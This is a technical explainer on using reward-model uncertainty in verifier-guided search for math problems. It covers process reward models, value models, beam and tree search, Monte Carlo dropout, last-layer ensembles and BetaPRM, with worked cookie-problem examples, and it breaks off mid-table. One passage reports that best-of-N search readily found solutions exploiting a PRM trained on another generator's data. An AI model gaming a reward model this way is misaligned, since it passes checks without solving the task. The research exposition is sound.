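# Using reward-model uncertainty to decide when to stop generating and which partial solution to extend

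## Searching for a solution with a learned verifier

Verifier-guided search gets more correct answers from a language model without retraining it. The model, called the generator, writes many attempts at a problem. A second model, the verifier, scores each attempt, and a program uses the scores to choose which attempt to return or extend. Most of the research is on mathematics, where solutions take several steps, a program can check the final answer, and an early mistake usually makes everything after it wrong.

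A verifier learns from a finite set of examples, so its scores are only estimates. A score can be reliable for one attempt and nearly worthless for the next, and the score alone does not show which. Some methods therefore also estimate the uncertainty of each score, and use it to decide when to stop generating and which partial solution to extend.

The basic pattern goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues. They fine-tuned a generator on 7,500 grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a separate model, the verifier, to predict the mark. For each new problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved performance about as much as making the generator thirty times larger would have.

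### What a score can mean

Later work mostly cuts a solution into steps, often one per line. The problem together with the steps written so far is a prefix, or partial solution. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines the success probability of a prefix as the chance that a given generator, continuing from it, reaches a correct final answer. This probability depends on the generator, so a large model might finish a prefix correctly nine times in ten while a small one finishes the same prefix correctly twice in ten.

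Cobbe and colleagues trained an outcome verifier, which learns only from whether the final answer is correct and is used to rank complete solutions. A process reward model (PRM) gives a score after each step, which in its original form estimates whether the step is correct. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, hired people to label the steps of 75,000 solutions, up to the first mistake in each, and released the 800,000 labels as a dataset called PRM800K. They ranked whole solutions by the product of the step scores, which is the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct.

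A value model is instead trained to predict whether the prefix will end in a correct answer, so its score estimates the probability of success. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that this is the better guide for a search, because choosing a prefix to extend depends on whether it is likely to reach a correct answer, not only on whether it is sound so far.

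A correct step doesn't always improve the chance of reaching a correct answer. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) point to generators that restate the problem or list its constraints. These steps are correct and get high step scores, but they bring the prefix no nearer to an answer. They therefore run two models side by side, one for the correctness of the step and one for the outcome. A prefix that contains an error can also still lead to a correct answer, because the generator may notice the error and repair it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some papers use "PRM" for models that behave like value functions. A PRM is also a value model when its labels record outcomes.

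### Labels from sampled continuations

Most PRMs now in use did not learn from human labels alone, because such labels are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labeller with a program. A language model writes several completions of each prefix in the training data, and the program counts how many end in the known correct answer. These completions are called Monte Carlo continuations, after the usual name for estimating a quantity by random sampling.

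Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, sampled 16 continuations per step. If 12 of the 16 succeed, the step's label is 12/16 = 0.75. If the continuations are independent draws, the standard error of that label is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 16), or about 0.11, so the true success probability could plausibly be 0.65 or 0.85. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations for every step of every training solution. Wang and colleagues sampled only eight per step, and Fadeeva and colleagues only ten.

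Training then adjusts the verifier so that its score ŷ comes close to the label y, usually by minimising the cross-entropy −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]. Averaged over many similar prefixes, this loss is smallest when the score equals their mean label, so the sampling noise in single labels largely cancels where the training data contain many similar prefixes, but not where they contain few. Yu, Gao and Wang in effect use just one continuation per prefix, by copying the right-or-wrong mark of a finished solution onto each of its prefixes. They prove that under a squared-error loss the best-fitting score for a prefix is still the share of training solutions starting with it that end correctly.

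A fractional label like this is a soft label. Wang and colleagues also define a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, and they trained on it because it fitted a standard language-modelling pipeline. With 16 continuations, a prefix gets a 1 whether one succeeds or twelve do, and a prefix with a success probability of only 0.1 would get a 1 about four times in five. The scores of a PRM trained on hard labels therefore need some correction before they can be read as success probabilities.

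Even soft labels can mislead a verifier meant to find errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, observe that continuations sometimes reach the right answer from a wrong step, and sometimes the wrong answer from a right one. They compared a PRM trained on 860,000 samples with Monte Carlo labels to one trained on 264,000 samples with human labels. The human-labelled model was better at locating the first mistake in a solution, with an F1 score of 56.5 out of 100 against 40.1. The Monte Carlo model was slightly better at picking the best of eight complete solutions, with 65.9% correct against 64.9%.

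### Best-of-N, beam search and tree search

A word problem from Cobbe and colleagues illustrates all three procedures. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? A correct solution calculates 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, then 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, then 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies per person. The scores below are invented.

**Best-of-N** samples N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 4, the generator might produce the answers 6, 3, 6 and 5, where the 3 comes from taking a batch to be one dozen and the 5 from taking a dozen to be ten. The verifier scores them 0.91, 0.40, 0.88 and 0.15, so the program returns the first. This method doesn't choose between partial solutions, but it still raises the question of when to stop. Here the first sample already scored 0.91 and the other three didn't improve on it, but on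 a harder problem four samples might be far too few.

A common variant adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer, so the answer 6 wins with a total of 1.79. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, counts the answers and needs no verifier. None of these methods can return a correct answer that the generator never wrote, so their accuracy cannot exceed coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k solutions is correct. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, coverage with eight solutions averaged 74.7%, while their Monte Carlo PRM achieved 65.9% by choosing among the eight.

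**Step-level beam search** brings the verifier in earlier. In the version that Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe, the generator writes K candidates for the next step, the program keeps the b prefixes with the highest scores, and each of these receives K/b new continuations, one step long. Take K = 4 and b = 2. The first round might give:

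- "4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies", 0.90
- "each batch holds 24 cookies", 0.84
- "4 × 12 = 48 cookies", 0.55
- "4 + 2 = 6 dozen cookies", 0.20

The program keeps the first two and generates two candidate next steps for each. The candidates for the first are "8 × 12 = 96" (0.93) and "8 × 10 = 80" (0.15), and those for the second are "4 × 24 = 96" (0.92) and "24 ÷ 16 = 1.5 cookies per person from each batch" (0.60). The program keeps the two prefixes that reach 96, and one more round gives the answer, 6.

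The last of the four candidates was also sound, since four batches at 1.5 cookies each also make 6. Beam search dropped it permanently based on one score, which did no harm here because better-scored routes survived. In every round, the program chooses which prefixes to extend, and the fixed values of K and b determine how many continuations each receives, no matter how close or uneven the scores are. The program could also stop branching once a prefix looks safe and let the generator finish.

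**Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS) can return to a prefix it passed over. It stores the prefixes as a tree and repeats a cycle: select a promising prefix, expand it with new steps, evaluate the result, and pass the value back up to every prefix on the path. Classical versions evaluate by playing a game to the end. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) describes how many modern versions instead get a value directly from a PRM or another evaluation function.

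*Alphazero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) chooses which step to extend with a rule from the game-playing program AlphaZero. Each possible step is scored by its average value so far plus a bonus of c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this step), where P is the generator's own probability for the step and c is a constant. The program extends the step with the highest score. Let c be 1 and consider two first steps with P = 0.5 each. "8 dozen" has had three visits and averages 0.80, while "48 cookies" has had one visit, at 0.50. Their scores are 1.05 and 1.00, so the program extends "8 dozen" again. If the average for "8 dozen" stays at 0.80, the scores become 1.02 and 1.06, and the program extends "48 cookies" next. That leads to "48 ÷ 16 = 3", which the verifier gives 0.10. The average for "48 cookies" falls to 0.30,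 and the search returns to "8 dozen".

The search makes each decision explicit. The selection rule picks the prefix, the number of steps added at each expansion sets how many continuations are generated, and someone must choose how many cycles to run before stopping. The bonus allows for uncertainty in a sense, but it depends only on the generator's preferences and on how often the search has visited a step. A value of 0.50 therefore enters the average in the same way whether the verifier was trained on thousands of similar prefixes or on none.

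Many current models do much of this search inside one long chain of reasoning, trying an approach, finding a mistake and going back, but verifiers are still used alongside them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses PRMs to prune prefixes in beam search, choose among finished responses, and reward individual steps during reinforcement learning. Long chains are harder for older PRM designs, which do not allow for recovery after a first error. When a small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the responses, selecting among them with a PRM trained on part of PRM800K gave 46.0% accuracy, below the 51.6% of a single sample. The paper's own PRM, which accounts for repaired errors, reached 63.3%.

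### Two prefixes with the same score

Suppose that the verifier gives 0.60 to two partial solutions to the cookie problem. The first begins "There are 4 batches and 16 people", and the training data contained thousands of openings like it. Its true success probability is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.65. The second takes the unusual route through 1.5 cookies per batch, and the training data contained almost nothing like it. Its true success probability is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.25. Both average 0.60, so if the program could generate only one continuation, extending either would give the same expected chance of success.

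With a budget of four continuations, the two prefixes are no longer alike. The chance that at least one continuation is correct is about 97% from the familiar prefix but about 84% from the unusual one, because in the bad case all four attempts often fail. A program that stops branching at any prefix with a success probability above 0.5 would be right about the familiar prefix but wrong half the time about the unusual one.

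When the program chooses which prefix to explore, the unusual one can become the better choice. A few trial continuations of the familiar prefix add almost no information. The same number from the unusual prefix may show that it is worth 0.95, once later steps return to the kind of text the verifier scores reliably, and the familiar prefix cannot be worth that much. Uncertainty about a score can therefore count against a prefix when deciding whether to stop, but in its favour when deciding where to search next. Both decisions need an estimate of that uncertainty as well as the score.

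The usual vocabulary divides the doubt in two. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains because the continuation is random, however good the verifier. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the verifier's limited training, and more data could reduce it. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, write the division as a sum, using the law of total variance. For an outcome that is either right or wrong, with p the success probability according to one plausible version of the verifier, it reads:

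total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. Both example prefixes have a total variance of 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, which splits into 0.2375 and 0.0025 for the familiar prefix and 0.1175 and 0.1225 for the unusual one. An ordinary verifier outputs only the mean, which determines the total but not the split, so estimating the second term requires an additional method.

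Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated verifier scores prefixes at about 0.7, about 70% of their continuations succeed. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between mean prediction and observed success rate, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. Park and colleagues point out that best-of-N and beam search don't need calibration to rank candidates. Squaring every score, for example, leaves the order unchanged, but it turns 0.85 into 0.72, which would change the decision of a rule that stops at 0.8. The tendency of PRMs to score too high therefore matters in practice for budgeting.

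Calibration also doesn't establish how far to trust a particular score. A verifier that gave every prefix the overall success rate would have zero expected calibration error but couldn't rank the prefixes. The score of 0.60 for the unusual prefix might also be perfectly calibrated, in that 60% of continuations would succeed across many similar prefixes.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For a verifier, it can come from harder problems or just from a different generator, whose solutions have different phrasing and mistakes. Snell and colleagues probably encountered it when they trained a verifier for solutions by Google's PaLM 2 on PRM800K, whose solutions come from GPT-4. Even plain best-of-N easily found solutions that exploited the resulting PRM. The researchers suspected that the change of generator was the cause, so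 they made new labels from PaLM 2's own continuations.

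## How a verifier can report its own uncertainty

A program needs a second number, a spread around the score, to tell apart the two cookie openings that both score 0.60. Several methods compute a spread, but they do not all measure the same thing. One method's spread shrinks as similar training data accumulates, while another's depends on how much the outcomes varied within that data, so two methods can give the wider spread to different openings.

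### The spread implied by a single score

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least compute uses only the verifier's score. For a score m, it is √(m(1 − m)), the standard deviation of an outcome that is 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.60 gives 0.49, a score of 0.95 gives 0.22, and a score of 0.99 gives 0.10.

This is the square root of the total variance, so it is the same for both cookie openings. Because it depends only on m, it adds no information beyond the score itself. It is largest for middling scores and smallest at the extremes, which makes a wrong solution with a score of 0.99 look safer than almost any other.

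Subtracting this proxy from the score barely affects the choice between two prefixes. If a program ranks them by m − 0.5√(m(1 − m)), nearly all prefixes stay in the order of their raw scores, because the expression rises with m for every score above about 0.05. If the program averages over the steps of a solution, the subtraction can favor a solution with a weaker step. Two steps at 0.9 have an average proxy of 0.30, while a step at 1.0 and a step at 0.8 average 0.20, so the second solution ranks higher even though both have a mean score of 0.9.

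*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the proxy with a spread that the verifier learns during training, using both in a method that stops best-of-N early. The learned spread gave higher accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points. But the two versions used different verifiers, so part of the gap may come from better scores rather than from the learned spread.

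It is unclear whether uncertainty measured from the generator can substitute for the verifier's own. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Metrics for LLM Target-Aware Search*, Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025) separate four kinds of uncertainty. Answer uncertainty is the entropy of the generator's answers when it is sampled repeatedly, and correctness uncertainty is the entropy of right versus wrong. They measure the other two by rephrasing the question several times. Disagreement between phrasings counts as epistemic uncertainty, and variation within each phrasing counts as aleatoric.

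Guo and colleagues sampled large trees of reasoning from three open models on four datasets, then checked how well six common measures ranked the points in the trees. The measures included the entropy of the generator's output probabilities and its stated confidence. Of the four kinds of uncertainty, most measures tracked correctness uncertainty worst, though a search for the right answer depends on correctness. Correctness uncertainty was also a poor guide to accuracy. Guo and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, but the definition contributes too, because correctness uncertainty is an entropy and, like m(1 − m), has the same value at 5% correct as at 95%.

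### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each update, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally disable it once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on. The program runs the verifier K times on the same prefix, with different units switched off each time, and gets K scores r₁, …, r_K. Song and colleagues apply this to PRMs and compute the usual sample statistics:

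mean = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

variance = [(r₁ − mean)² + … + (r_K − mean)²] / (K − 1)

Suppose five passes over the familiar cookie opening give 0.58, 0.62, 0.55, 0.63 and 0.62, and five over the unusual one give 0.91, 0.30, 0.85, 0.22 and 0.72. Both means are 0.60, but the standard deviations are 0.03 and 0.32.

The justification is Bayesian. Many different settings of a network's weights would fit the training data about equally well, and each pattern of switched-off units represents one of them. These settings must all give similar scores to a prefix that resembles many in the training data, but their scores can differ on other prefixes, so the variance across passes estimates the epistemic term of the total variance.

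Song and colleagues give an example from a beam search on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. The Math-Shepherd PRM scored a step with a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one, so the standard deviations were about 0.18 and 0.03. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score would have ranked the correct step higher. In another example, a correct step with unconventional wording got a low score and a high variance, so high variance doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low.

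They also ran a more systematic test with two PRMs, two generators and 50 problems. Variance was higher and search accuracy lower when a PRM scored solutions from a generator unlike the source of its training data. This is good evidence that variance rises under distribution shift, but weaker evidence that it identifies which individual scores are wrong, because there were only four PRM-generator pairs and the generators also differ in ability.

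The method needs no retraining, but every pass requires extra computation. On the researchers' hardware, generating one reasoning step took 571 milliseconds, about as long as 18 PRM passes with dropout at 32 milliseconds each. Accuracy improved with more initial passes but levelled off near seven. Scoring ten candidates seven times each takes about as long as generating four more steps, so a program has less time to generate new candidates.

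A standard deviation computed from seven passes typically has an error of about 30% if the scores are close to normally distributed. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.18 from 0.03, but not from 0.15.

The dropout rate, the fraction of units switched off, also matters. Song and colleagues tried rates from 0.01 to 0.20. Low rates produced too little variation to reveal doubtful scores, and high rates made the scores themselves unstable. The best rate was near 0.07 for the Math-Shepherd PRM and near 0.10 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They judged the rates by search accuracy, not by comparing the variance with the PRM's actual errors. A variance such as 0.032 is therefore useful for comparing prefixes under one PRM and one rate, but it has no fixed meaning, and a threshold that works for one PRM may fail for another.

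The Bayesian justification for Monte Carlo dropout may also not hold for PRMs trained without dropout. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) leaves Monte Carlo dropout out of its comparison because the method requires a model trained with dropout, and the study's language models were trained without it. Developers build PRMs from similar language models. In a PRM trained without dropout, repeated passes show how much the score changes when parts of the network are missing, which may correlate with a lack of training data but doesn't measure it directly.

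The dropout passes also all come from one trained verifier. If training taught a PRM to associate tidy formatting with correct answers, most of its thinned-out versions will make the same association. They will give similarly high scores to a tidy wrong solution, so the variance will be low.

### An ensemble in the last layer

An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for reward models trained on human preferences, describes ensembles as the predominant approach in that field. The simplest ensembles have members that differ only in their random seeds, though some researchers also train each member on a different resampling of the data.

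Ten full verifiers would need ten training runs and ten passes per prefix. Many researchers therefore use one large network and train several small output layers, called heads, on top of it. The mean of the heads' outputs is the score, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. Heads trained on the same data may learn the same function, so the version in *RewardUQ* penalises each head for moving away from its own random starting weights.

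Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, build a particularly cheap ensemble into the last layer of a value model. For a given prefix, the value is:

v = xb + x(W + W₀)ζ

Here x is the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer produces for the prefix, and b is a learned set of weights, so xb is the ordinary score. W₀ has ten columns of fixed random weights, and W has ten columns of learned weights. ζ is a list of ten random numbers, and each new draw of ζ gives a new value v for the same prefix. Setting ζ to zero gives the ordinary score. If the ten numbers are independent standard normal draws, v has mean xb and a standard deviation equal to the length of the vector x(W + W₀).

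The training procedure explains why this spread should shrink where data are dense. In training, ζ has a 1 or a −1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. Write aᵢ for the i-th entry of x(W + W₀). The model then produces the values xb + aᵢ and xb − aᵢ for each of the ten columns, and the loss is the average squared difference between these twenty values and y, the right-or-wrong mark of the finished solution. When the squares are multiplied out, the cross terms cancel:

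loss = (xb − y)² + average of aᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary loss of the value model. The second term, which doesn't contain y, pushes W to cancel W₀ on every prefix in the training data.

For example, suppose x is (1, 0) for the familiar cookie opening and (0, 1) for the unusual one, and both rows of W₀ are (0.21, −0.28). If W starts at zero, the spread is 0.35 for both openings. Training on thousands of familiar prefixes then moves the first row of W to (−0.18, 0.24). The first rows of W₀ and W now sum to (0.03, −0.04), so the spread for the familiar opening falls to 0.05. No training prefix changes the second row, so the spread for the unusual opening is still 0.35.

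The spread therefore measures how well the training data cover a prefix, not how often the generator fails from it. A common prefix with a success probability of one half can have a very small spread, which is how epistemic uncertainty should behave.

The same formula implies that W becomes exactly −W₀ if the training prefixes cover every direction of x and training continues until the loss is as small as possible. The spread is then zero everywhere, even for prefixes unlike anything in the data, so the method depends on training stopping before that point. Yu and colleagues trained for one pass through the data and used two scaling constants to balance W against W₀.

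The value model needs no extra training data. At inference, the large network runs once per prefix, and each further draw of the value v takes only a small multiplication. The selection method, Group Thompson Sampling, can therefore draw a random value for every candidate with little extra computation.

However, all ten columns share the same x. The training procedure stops the uncertainty term from changing the large network, so x contains only what the network learned for predicting success. If an unusual argument and a familiar one produce almost the same x, both get a small spread. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction with low uncertainty can still be wrong. They also report that uncertainty helped little on MATH, where the value model performed poorly.

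### Predicting a mean and a concentration

Li and colleagues take a different approach with BetaPRM, which learns to output the spread of its own estimate in a single pass. Ordinary soft labels assign 0.8 to a prefix whether 4 of 5 continuations succeed or 80 of 100 do, but BetaPRM keeps the counts. Let s be the number of successes among n continuations from a prefix. Given a success probability p, s follows a binomial distribution. Since p is unknown, the model predicts a Beta distribution over its possible values, which range from 0 to 1.

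A mean m and a concentration κ define a Beta distribution. The mean is the ordinary score. The concentration sets how tightly the distribution gathers around m, and can be read as the number of observed continuations that would give as much evidence as the prediction. The usual parameters, α = mκ and β = (1 − m)κ, behave like counts of earlier successes and failures.

Take a mean of 0.8. With κ = 4, the prediction is worth 3.2 successes and 0.8 failures. If a program then samples four more continuations and all of them fail, the updated mean is 3.2/8 = 0.40. With κ = 99, the same four failures lower the mean only to 79.2/103 = 0.77. The standard deviation is:

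σ = √(m(1 − m) / (κ + 1))

This gives √(0.16/5) = 0.18 for κ = 4 and √(0.16/100) = 0.04 for κ = 99. The proxy from a single score would be 0.40 in both cases.

A marker follows each step of a solution. As in many PRMs, comparing the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" at the marker gives m. A small linear layer takes the network's internal state at the same marker as input and outputs κ, which starts at 4. The layer adds negligible computation at inference.

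No training example comes with a correct value of κ, so the model has to learn it from the counts. Averaging the binomial distribution over the predicted Beta distribution gives the Beta-Binomial distribution:

P(s successes out of n) = C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n, and B is the Beta function. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. For a mean of 0.8 and 16 continuations, the loss is as follows.

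| Predicted concentration | 13 of 16 succeed | 8 of 16 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 4 | probability 0.104, loss 2.26 | probability 0.034, loss 3.37 |
| κ = 99 | probability 0.229, loss 1.47 | probability 0.009, loss 4.75 |

A high concentration κ helps when the count is close to the prediction and hurts a lot when it is not. Over many similar prefixes, the best κ is the one that matches how widely the success rates vary. With m = 0.8 and n = 16, random sampling alone gives the observed share a standard deviation of 0.10. The predicted standard deviation is 0.11 at a concentration of 99 and 0.20 at a concentration of 4. With 16 continuations, it is therefore easy to distinguish low concentrations from high ones but hard to distinguish 99 from 1,000.

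With only one continuation per prefix, the formula reduces to m for a success and 1 − m for a failure, so the concentration drops out and the model cannot learn it. Hard labels don't work either, because they discard the count. Li and colleagues knew of only one public PRM dataset with counts, VisualPRM400K-v1.1, which has 16 continuations per prefix. Its questions include images, so their experiments use multimodal models, though the method doesn't require images.

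A second term in the loss, 0.05 × |m − s/n| × κ, penalises a high concentration κ when the mean m differs from the observed share of successes s/n. During training, m is held fixed within this term, so the penalty changes only κ. In the example with 8 successes out of 16, the penalty is 1.49 for κ = 99 and 0.06 for κ = 4. Removing the penalty lowered average accuracy in best-of-16 selection from 36.65% to 35.63%, and accuracy fell on all four benchmarks.

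The penalty can only lower κ, and it applies even when m is perfect, because an observed share almost never equals the true success probability exactly. The trained concentration is therefore somewhat lower than the counts alone would justify. This is harmless for comparing prefixes, but it is a reason not to read σ as an exact standard error.

### Choosing among finished solutions with BetaPRM

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on best-of-16 selection with four base models. They compared it with a standard PRM that had the same base model and data and was trained by cross-entropy on s/n. Both verifiers chose from the same sets of solutions, all produced by one generator. The standard PRM picked the solution with the highest average step score. BetaPRM's selection used the average step score minus a penalty proportional to the share of steps whose σ exceeded a threshold.

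| Base model of the verifier | Standard PRM | BetaPRM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 36.5% | 37.7% | 1.29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.7% | 37.2% | 1.46 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 33.3% | 36.7% | 3.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2% | 37.8% | 2.66 |

These are averages over four benchmarks of mathematical problems with images, where a single sample from the generator averages 28.7%. BetaPRM scored higher in fifteen of the sixteen individual comparisons and tied in the other. The gains are largest where the standard PRM was weakest, and all four BetaPRMs have similar scores.

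It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the uncertainty estimate. BetaPRM differs from the standard PRM in its loss, which may improve m, and in its selection rule, which uses σ. The researchers also chose the penalty weight and the threshold from fifteen combinations, while the standard PRM had nothing to tune. The comparison does not include a ranking by BetaPRM's mean alone, which would separate these effects. The ablation of the extra penalty is more informative because that term acts directly on κ. Its effect of about one point suggests that the concentration contributes.

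BetaPRM is better than the standard PRM at comparing whole solutions, but the two were about equal on a separate test of finding wrong steps. Depending on the base model, BetaPRM's F1 score was 60.97 to 62.91 out of 100, and the standard PRM's was 60.69 to 62.23.

### Splitting the total variance

A Beta distribution makes the division of total variance explicit. For mean m and concentration κ:

m(1 − m) = m(1 − m) × κ/(κ + 1) + m(1 − m) × 1/(κ + 1)

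The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part, which equals σ². At a mean of 0.8, the total is 0.16. When κ is 4, the aleatoric part is 0.128 and the epistemic part is 0.032. When κ is 99, they are 0.1584 and 0.0016.

For the two cookie openings, a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.60 reproduces the epistemic parts, 0.0025 and 0.1225, if the concentration κ is 95 for the familiar opening and about 0.96 for the unusual one. When κ is 0.96, most of the probability lies near 0 and 1, which suits a prefix that is either very good or rather bad.

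The spread in a verifier's predicted distribution of success probabilities can come from the generator's randomness rather than the verifier's own uncertainty. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier to output a histogram of the success probability after the next step. Suppose a generator has written "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" and will continue with either "8 × 12 = 96", which almost surely leads to the right answer, or "8 × 10 = 80", which almost surely doesn't. Even a perfect verifier would then output a histogram with one peak near 1 and another near 0. The histogram's width comes from the generator's random choice, so it belongs to the aleatoric part.

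Sun and colleagues use the histogram to reduce sampling noise in the training labels by combining each step's estimate with the next step's. In their simulation, this made estimates from eight continuations per step about as accurate as estimates from ten. With a verifier based on DeepSeekMath 7B, it raised best-of-128 accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 25.0% to 26.6%. The histogram alone did not clearly improve on ordinary cross-entropy training, which scored 25.8%. However, a search can use the histogram's width, which a single score doesn't provide, to find points where the choice of the next step matters a great deal.

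### Can the concentration warn about unfamiliar inputs?

BetaPRM resembles a wider family of methods called evidential deep learning. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these as networks that output the parameters of a distribution, which lets them estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one pass. They avoid the extra computation of an ensemble, which makes them attractive for search. But a warning is most useful when a prefix is unlike the verifier's training data, and there are reasons to doubt that a learned concentration will flag such prefixes.

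The training loss affects κ only through the prefixes in the training data. For any other prefix, κ is whatever the linear layer produces from the network's internal state, and nothing pulls it towards a low value or back to its starting value of 4. In the last-layer ensemble, by contrast, the random weights keep contributing to the output wherever training has not cancelled them.

κ can also be low on familiar inputs, because prefixes that look alike to the network can have different success rates. If half of a thousand such training prefixes have a success probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.25, the best concentration is low, and it would still be low with a million of them. The second term of the variance split therefore does not go to zero as data of the same kind accumulate, whereas truly epistemic uncertainty would. In this example, it would shrink only if the network learned to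 tell the two groups apart.

By contrast, the last-layer ensemble would have a small spread on these prefixes, because the network was trained on a thousand of them. For a program choosing where to explore, κ is more useful here, since a few trial continuations would show which group a prefix belongs to. When the training data contains nothing similar to a prefix, the ensemble deserves more trust.

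PRMs make larger errors on unfamiliar problems. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM on VisualPRM400K-v1.1 without one of its sources, a set of geometry problems called Geometry3K. On new examples from a source the PRM had trained on, its errors centred on zero. On Geometry3K they were much larger, even though the same generator had produced the labels. To be useful, a concentration would have to be lower on such problems.

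Li and colleagues don't report whether it does. They show that κ varies from prefix to prefix, so the model doesn't assign the same confidence to everything. The average κ drops early in training and later recovers, with the highest values recovering most. These results concern prefixes from the training data. The selection gains on other benchmarks are indirect evidence, and σ is only one of the things that changed.

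Research on question answering gives some reason for caution. *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) found that information-based measures worked well on familiar kinds of question, but that density-based measures and asking the model whether its answer was true worked better on unfamiliar ones. A density-based measure estimates how close an input lies to known data, which BetaPRM's loss does not train κ to represent. The paper did not test PRMs, so the parallel is only suggestive.

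One kind of error is out of reach for κ in any case. Qiao and colleagues divide a PRM's error into two parts:

score − p₂ = (score − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂)

Here p₁ is the success probability for the generator that produced the training labels, and p₂ is the success probability for the generator now in use. The first part is the PRM's error in predicting p₁. The second arises because the two generators differ in ability. BetaPRM learns only from the first generator's counts, so its concentration can at best describe the first part. If a strong generator produced the labels and a weaker one is doing the search, BetaPRM can predict p₁ perfectly with a high concentration and still greatly overestimate p₂. Quantile and ensemble corrections address that overestimation.

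The experiment by Qiao and colleagues would directly test the concentration, κ. Someone could train BetaPRM without Geometry3K, then check whether κ is lower on Geometry3K problems and whether the errors there are about as large as σ predicts.

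## Correcting scores that are too optimistic

A PRM's score usually overestimates the probability of success, so a program that stops when the score reaches 0.8 often stops at prefixes whose true probability is much lower. One common cause is that the generator doing the search is weaker than the one that produced the training labels. Qiao and colleagues divide the error into two parts, the PRM's error in predicting the labelling generator's success rate and the error from this change of generator.

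Suppose the labelling generator finishes one opening of the cookie problem correctly 90% of the time, a smaller generator finishes it correctly 60% of the time, and the PRM scores it 0.88. The score is then 0.28 too high for the smaller generator. This error is the sum of −0.02, the PRM's error in predicting the labelling generator's success rate, and +0.30, the difference between the two generators' success rates. More labels from the labelling generator would not reduce the 0.30. If the generator in use were stronger than the labelling generator, the second part would be negative and the score could be too low.

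Strong generators also repair mistakes, which raises the labels of wrong steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the continuations, the two agreed on 61% of steps. Agreement rose to 68% after a language model filtered out continuations that had succeeded by correcting the step being labeled. A weaker generator would probably make fewer of these repairs, so unfiltered labels from a strong generator would overrate the weaker one's wrong steps.

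A hard label is 1 if even one completion succeeds, so it can overstate the probability of success even for the generator that produced it. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that hard labels worked better than soft ones after they kept only the solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed on the location of the error. They wanted a PRM that scores whether steps are correct, and such a PRM should give a correct first step a score near 1 even on a problem that the generator almost never solves. Part of the overestimation therefore arises because the score measures correctness rather than the probability of success, and a program that needs that probability has to convert the score.

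### How large the errors are

Park and colleagues measured the errors of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues released, with six generators. They used 500 problems from MATH (MATH500) and 60 much harder ones from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). For each prefix, they compared the score with the share of continuations that succeeded. The table shows the expected calibration error before and after their correction, alongside the accuracy of a single sample.

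| Generator | MATH500 accuracy | Error before | Error after | AIME accuracy | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
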